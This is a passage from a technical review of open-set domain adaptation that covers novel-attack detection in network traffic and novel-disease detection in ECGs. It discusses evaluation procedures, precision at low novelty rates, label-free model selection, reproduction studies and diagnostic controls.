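The Dandelion network identified the correct class more often than the other methods on every task, with accuracy between 53.8% and 76.2%. It was fast enough for live traffic, taking about 0.1 milliseconds per record, compared with about 1.6 for SR-OSDA and AMS. Its lead was sometimes small on the simpler task of distinguishing attacks from normal traffic. In one test with CICIDS2017 as the source and the weather meter as the target, it scored 63.1% and PGL scored 62.2%.

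These results are weak evidence of how well the method detects novel attacks, because Wu and colleagues report no separate UNK. If a fifth of the records were novel attacks, a model that classified 79% of the other records correctly and never returned "unknown" would also have an accuracy of about 63.5%. Accuracy at telling attacks from normal traffic doesn't measure detection of novel attacks either, because a novel attack mistaken for a known one counts as correct.

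In Wu and colleagues' ablation on three tasks, accuracy for naming the class fell from 70.7% to 65.4% without the artificial unknown points, to 60.2% without the graph alignment, and to 43.4% without any domain adaptation. Of the individual losses, removing the semantic correction reduced accuracy the most, to 50.5%. This is hard to understand, because that loss also pushes apart the average probabilities for the same class in the two domains. For a single class, it is lowest when the classifier gives source and target records different labels. Wu and colleagues argue that this draws attention to easily confused classes, but an independent replication would be useful before anyone relies on it.

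They chose the method's settings by grid search with cross-validation and used the same settings for all tasks. If they scored the candidate settings by target accuracy, the search used target labels even though the training did not.

### One set of features for all network traffic

Network operators may be able to avoid the problem of different features by recording the same variables on every network. *DI-NIDS* (2022), on intrusion detection across networks, cites a 2021 proposal to give intrusion datasets a standard feature set. It also cites a group of datasets in NetFlow, a format that summarizes each connection by variables such as its duration and the number of bytes sent.

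When both domains use standard features, a single mapping can serve both, so swapped classes are less likely and the domains' supports can again be compared directly. Detectors such as CoLOR can then run on the records without target labels. For a network operator, converting records to standard features is equivalent to converting the hospital's paper tracings to the archive's signal format before training.

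The conversion requires the original traffic. If an archive kept only 31 computed variables per connection, nobody can compute a standard variable that depends on discarded data. Standard traffic features also can't replace sensor readings, and some attacks may show up only in those readings. Background shift remains too, because normal traffic from a weather meter and from an office network will differ however it is recorded.

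Recent work on intrusion detection still treats unseen attacks as an open problem. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) cites the Dandelion network as an example of domain adaptation for this purpose. *MI²DAS* (2026), a system for industrial IoT networks, uses a simpler detection method. It first separates abnormal traffic from normal traffic, then uses standard novelty detectors, such as one-class support vector machines and isolation forests, to separate unknown attacks from known ones. It pools the unknown attacks for later updates, so an attack that was novel at first can become a known class.

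## Testing a detector before relying on it

A hospital that wants to use one of these detectors has no labelled examples of the diseases it hopes to detect, but it can test the detector on a known disease instead. It removes that diagnosis from the training data, leaves patients with the diagnosis in the target data, and counts how many of them the detector flags. Chaudhari and colleagues built their experiments this way, and the procedure below extends their design.

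### A test procedure

1. Build a target domain that has labels. Split the archive by something recorded with each ECG, such as the clinic, the machine or the patient's age, and use one part as the source and the other as the target. Keep the target labels out of training and use them only for scoring.
2. Hold out one known diagnosis. Remove it completely from the source part, including recordings that list it as a second diagnosis.
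3. Vary how similar the held-out diagnosis is to the remaining ones. To rank the candidates, train an ordinary classifier on all the diagnoses and count how often it confuses each one with another.
4. Vary the strength of the background shift. Start without any shift, then change the mix of patients in the target from 50:50 to 80:20 and 95:5. Test a new machine or scanner separately, because it changes the inputs themselves.
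5. Vary the novel share by removing some of the held-out patients from the target. Include a run with none of them, where every flagged tracing is a false alarm.
6. Repeat everything with several held-out diagnoses and several random seeds.
7. Report three numbers for each condition: the fraction of novel inputs flagged, the fraction of known inputs flagged, and the fraction of accepted known inputs that get the right diagnosis.

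Steps 4 and 5 should include a run with both a strong shift and a small novel share. The domain discriminator's failure on SUN397 depended on both, so a test that started from easy conditions and changed one thing at a time could have missed it.

Recall is hard to measure precisely when the novel share is small. If 1% of 2,000 target tracings are novel, there are only 20 to find, and the measured recall of a detector whose true recall is 50% could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 70%. For most methods, the share matters only in the data that the detector adapts to, so the hospital can keep that share at 1% and measure recall on 400 other patients with the held-out diagnosis. This narrows the range to about 45–55%. It doesn't work for a method that sets its threshold from the same batch it scores.

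Published results show why step 6 is needed. On CIFAR100, CoLOR had the highest average AUROC but came first in only 10 of 25 runs, while ARPL came first in 8. Bucci and colleagues ran each test three times, and when STA (max variant) adapted from artistic images to product pictures on Office-Home, its UNK averaged 48.4% with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. They also tested four levels of openness, from 40 known classes down to 5, with three choices of known classes at each level.

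Step 7 requires three numbers because OS\* combines two different errors. An OS\* of 80% could mean that the detector sends a fifth of patients from known classes for an unnecessary review, or that it gives a fifth of them the wrong diagnosis.

### How rarity changes what a warning means

Suppose that a detector flags 50% of novel tracings (its recall, *R*) and 5% of known ones (its false-alarm rate, *F*). The fraction of flagged tracings that are novel is

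$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha R}{\alpha R + (1-\alpha) F}$$

For 10,000 tracings, this gives:

| Novel share | Novel tracings flagged | Known tracings flagged | Flagged tracings that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 91% |
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 1% |

The detector, its AUROC and its HOS are the same in every row. The AUROC is 88% if the scores of known and novel tracings are normally distributed with equal spread. The HOS is 65.5% if the detector correctly diagnoses every known tracing it accepts. The cardiologists cannot tell from either number whether most warnings will be right or wrong.

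A stricter threshold would make the detector's warnings more reliable but sharply reduce its recall. If 1% of examples are novel, reaching 50% precision would require lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, and recall would then be only 5%.

A detector can also have a higher HOS yet create far more work. A second detector that flags 80% of novel tracings and 20% of known ones has an HOS of 80%, about 14 points higher than the first. At a novel share of 1%, it finds 30 more novel tracings but raises 1,485 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed diseases are and how many tracings the cardiologists can review.

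The hospital should therefore calculate how many warnings it would get at the shares of novel cases it expects. Benchmarks can be a poor guide here because, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, existing ones focus on large novel classes.

Checking for missed cases after the detector is in use takes much more reading. When 1% of tracings are novel, the detector in the table accepts 9,455 tracings, of which 50 are novel. If a cardiologist reads 300 of these at random, the sample has about a one in five chance of containing no novel tracings.

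### Choosing settings without target labels

Every detector has settings, such as a threshold, the weight of each loss and the length of training. The usual way to choose them is to train a model with each candidate setting, score the models on validation data and keep the best. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that in domain adaptation it is unclear which data to validate on and, without target labels, what to measure.

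Many researchers have avoided the problem by using the target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports that most papers choose among saved versions of a model by their accuracy on the target, although unsupervised domain adaptation assumes that no target labels exist. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own model without target labels, but notes that the results reported for all the methods it compares against are their best accuracies according to those labels.

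Validating on source data avoids this but can favour models that barely adapt. With *SALUDA* (2023), a method for laser-scanner data from cars, choosing by source accuracy gave the model that differed least from one trained only on the source. Two scores computed from unlabelled target data led to better choices.

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) measured how well such label-free scores work in closed-set adaptation. They tested 20 methods that work on fixed features, plus several deep networks, on images, text, tables and brain signals. The eight real datasets gave 51 source-target pairs.

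They used nested cross-validation. The outer loop set aside 20% of the data for the final test, and the inner loop split the rest again and chose the settings using a label-free score. They then trained a model with those settings and measured its accuracy on the test data. For comparison, they also chose settings using the target labels.

| Score used to choose settings | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
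|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | Correct predictions on labelled target data | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | Source labels recovered after adapting to the target and back again | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Source accuracy, with more weight on inputs that resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Agreement between predictions on mixed target inputs and the labels made for them | 0.34 |
| Prediction entropy, soft neighbourhood density, deep embedded validation | Confidence, closeness of similar predictions, and weighted source performance in the representation space | At most 0.06 |

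Even the better scores are imprecise. When circular validation or importance weighting gave a score close to 1, target accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10% in accuracy when Lalou and colleagues chose settings without target labels. On Office-31, a classifier with no adaptation labeled 65% of target images correctly. None of the 20 methods exceeded 66%, and transfer component analysis fell to 4%.

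These results may still be slightly optimistic. For each method, Lalou and colleagues reported the label-free score that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets, so target labels influenced the choice of score.

The near-zero correlation for soft neighbourhood density also shows that a plausible assumption is not enough to make a measure reliable. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed this measure in *Tune it the Right Way* because a good source classifier should place target inputs of the same class close together, but a dense group of inputs can still have the wrong label.

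Novel classes make these scores less informative still:

- Prediction entropy improves when a model confidently gives novel tracings a known diagnosis.
- Importance weighting uses labelled source data, which contain no novel inputs, so it can't measure how many the model misses.
- Circular validation can give a perfect score to a model that swaps two diagnoses. If adapting back makes the same wrong match, it reverses the swap and recovers every source label.

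Stand-in classes are a better basis for choosing an open-set detector's settings. The temperature selection for CLIP distillation described earlier does this by treating half of the source classes as novel. A hospital can use some held-out diagnoses to choose settings and others for the final test, so that the test measures how well the settings work on diagnoses that weren't used to choose them. This still assumes that a real novel disease differs from the known diagnoses in roughly the way the held-out ones do.

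### Re-tests of published methods

Bucci and colleagues carried out an early reproduction study in 2020. They reran three methods with the original code and the published settings, and in some cases consulted the original researchers. Every score came out lower than the published one:

| Method | Benchmark and backbone | Published OS (%) | OS when rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA | Office-31, ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 90.6 |
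| UAN | Office-31, ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| OSBP | Office-31, VGGNet | 89.1 | 84.2 |
| STA | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| UAN | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 75.1 |

Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, since STA's result on Office-31 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs. But Bucci and colleagues also found that STA's code didn't match its paper. The paper described a similarity score based on a maximum, while the code used a sum. The paper also specified cross-validation for choosing the learning rate, but the code had no routine for it. UAN's code measured accuracy on the test data after every pass through the training data and reported the best value, whereas Bucci and colleagues used the value from the final pass.

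The same reruns produced the separate OS\* and UNK values that Bucci and colleagues used to argue for HOS.

This comparison wasn't neutral, because the researchers were testing these methods against their own, ROS. They also trained ROS for different lengths of time on different benchmarks and reduced one loss weight from 0.1 to 0.001 on Office-Home. A hospital without target labels would have no obvious way to choose those settings.

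*A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) is closer to the ECG case, because its inputs are recordings over time. Two of its three datasets, HAR and HHAR, contain readings from body-worn sensors during six activities, and the third, EDF, contains brain recordings from five sleep stages. In each test, the target had novel classes, the source had some classes missing from the target, and the source data were unavailable during adaptation.

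The benchmark covers four source-free methods:

- UMAD trains two classifiers to use different evidence and treats disagreement between them as a sign of a novel class.
- GLC groups the target data into clusters and compares each known class with everything else.
- GLC++ adds a loss that helps distinguish different novel classes from each other.
- LEAD uses the part of the representation that the source classifier ignores, as described earlier.

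Mussard and colleagues combined each method with seven networks. Four of them, a CNN (convolutional network), TFE, S3 and TSLANet, were designed for time series or served as a standard baseline. The other three, Mantis, Moment and Chronos, were large pretrained models whose weights stayed fixed while a small trainable network on top adapted to the target.

Mussard and colleagues chose settings by running 20 trials per combination and scoring them by HOS on three or five source-target pairs. They then tested on ten other pairs, with ten random seeds for each. Using separate pairs keeps the final test fair, but the validation pairs need target labels, as they acknowledge. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how open-set methods perform when settings are chosen without target labels, which *SKADA-Bench* does for closed-set methods.

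The table gives each method's highest HOS in per cent and the network that achieved it. UniJDOT, an adaptation method by the same team, does use the source data.

| Method | HAR | HHAR | EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniJDOT (uses source data) | 82.5 (Mantis) | 61.2 (TFE) | 55.6 (TFE) |
| UMAD | 64.6 (TFE) | 53.7 (CNN) | 49.3 (TSLANet) |
| GLC | 54.0 (TSLANet) | 45.5 (S3) | 46.7 (CNN) |
| GLC++ | 59.6 (Mantis) | 47.7 (S3) | 49.5 (CNN) |
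| LEAD | 57.8 (Mantis) | 52.2 (S3) | 46.2 (CNN) |

Picking the best network after seeing the test results makes every method look better than it would in practice. UMAD leads the source-free methods on two datasets and is almost level with GLC++ on the third, but it needs a source model trained with its own two-classifier design, so a hospital that receives an ordinary trained model can't use it.

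UniJDOT leads every source-free method here by 6 to 18 points, whereas giving up the source data seemed to do little harm on image benchmarks. Changing the network can make an even larger difference. LEAD's HOS on HHAR was 17.8% with TSLANet and 52.2% with S3. The pretrained models were competitive on HAR, where Mantis gave three of the five methods their best result, but they generally did no better than the smaller networks on HHAR and EDF.

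The clearest problem was the threshold. GLC, GLC++ and LEAD reject an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a fixed threshold. For GLC with a CNN on HAR, HOS rose gradually as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.9, then dropped abruptly to zero. With Mantis or Chronos, HOS was close to zero at most thresholds, with one narrow peak. The best threshold also differed between source-target pairs of the same dataset. On Office photographs, by contrast, GLC's HOS stayed high over a wide range of thresholds.

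Mussard and colleagues replaced the fixed value with a threshold computed from the unlabelled target scores. They mainly used Yen's criterion, which, like Otsu's method, splits the scores into two groups. For the three methods with fixed thresholds, the change raised HOS in 58 of 63 combinations of method, network and dataset, even though the fixed thresholds had been chosen using labelled data. For GLC++ with Mantis on HAR, HOS rose from 8.5% to 59.6%.

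The conclusion that the change "consistently improves performance" is too strong, because HOS fell in four combinations, by as much as 14.9 points. The criterion for splitting the scores can also matter. GLC with Chronos on HAR reached 50.6% with Yen's criterion, 42.9% with Otsu's and 40.3% with Li's. The benchmark doesn't vary the share of novel recordings, so it gives little reason to trust these splits when only 1% are novel.

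### Three controls for different feature spaces

The noise experiments described earlier suggest three controls for checking whether the source data helped. The hospital should run all three with the same labelled tracings, rejection rule and estimate of α.

| Control | If the score is about the same as the full method's | If the score is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the labelled target data alone | The archive and the unlabelled tracings add nothing | At least one of them helps |
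| Replace the archive with noise that has one separate group per class | The archive's recordings aren't contributing | Something in the recordings helps |
| Give all archive recordings of each diagnosis the label of another diagnosis | The method doesn't use the real link between archive and hospital diagnoses | The link matters, for instance because the same diagnoses are similar in both domains |

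If a control scores higher than the full method, the component that the control removes or changes is probably hurting performance. For example, if the model trained on target labels alone scores higher, that suggests negative transfer.

The model trained on target labels can be simple. Yao and colleagues used a support vector machine and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The hospital could also add a semi-supervised method that uses all of its own tracings and none of the archive, to separate the benefit of the archive from that of the unlabelled tracings.

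The third control has to swap labels between whole classes. If the hospital instead shuffled labels between individual recordings, each label would cover a mixture of diagnoses. The score would then probably fall even for a method that only needs the recordings grouped by class, so the result wouldn't show whether the meaning of the labels matters.

Each control should report OS\* and UNK separately. For example, RL-OSHeDA's advantage over supervised learning on the ECGs was entirely in UNK. If replacing the source ECGs with noise gave the same advantage, it would come from the training method or the unlabelled data, not the source ECGs.

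### Diagnosing common failures

Different failures can produce the same HOS, so the hospital needs to look at the individual errors. The checks below use the stand-in tests and small samples labeled by a cardiologist.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags few known inputs in the source but many in the target | False alarms from background shift | Run the test with no novel inputs, and compare false-alarm rates by machine, clinic and patient group |
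| Accuracy on known classes is high, but the detector misses most inputs from a held-out class and gives them the same known label | Alignment has absorbed the novel class, or the representation lacks the features that distinguish it | Compare recall with and without alignment, then train a classifier with the true labels to see whether the representation can separate the class |
| Novel recall is good, but most inputs of class A get label B and most of class B get label A | The mapping has swapped two known classes | Label a few target inputs per class that played no part in training, and repeat the training from several random starts |
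| The fraction flagged follows the value of α given to the method, even when the true share changes | The method relies on a wrong novel share | Rerun it with half and double the value, then change the true share in the stand-in test and see whether the estimate follows |
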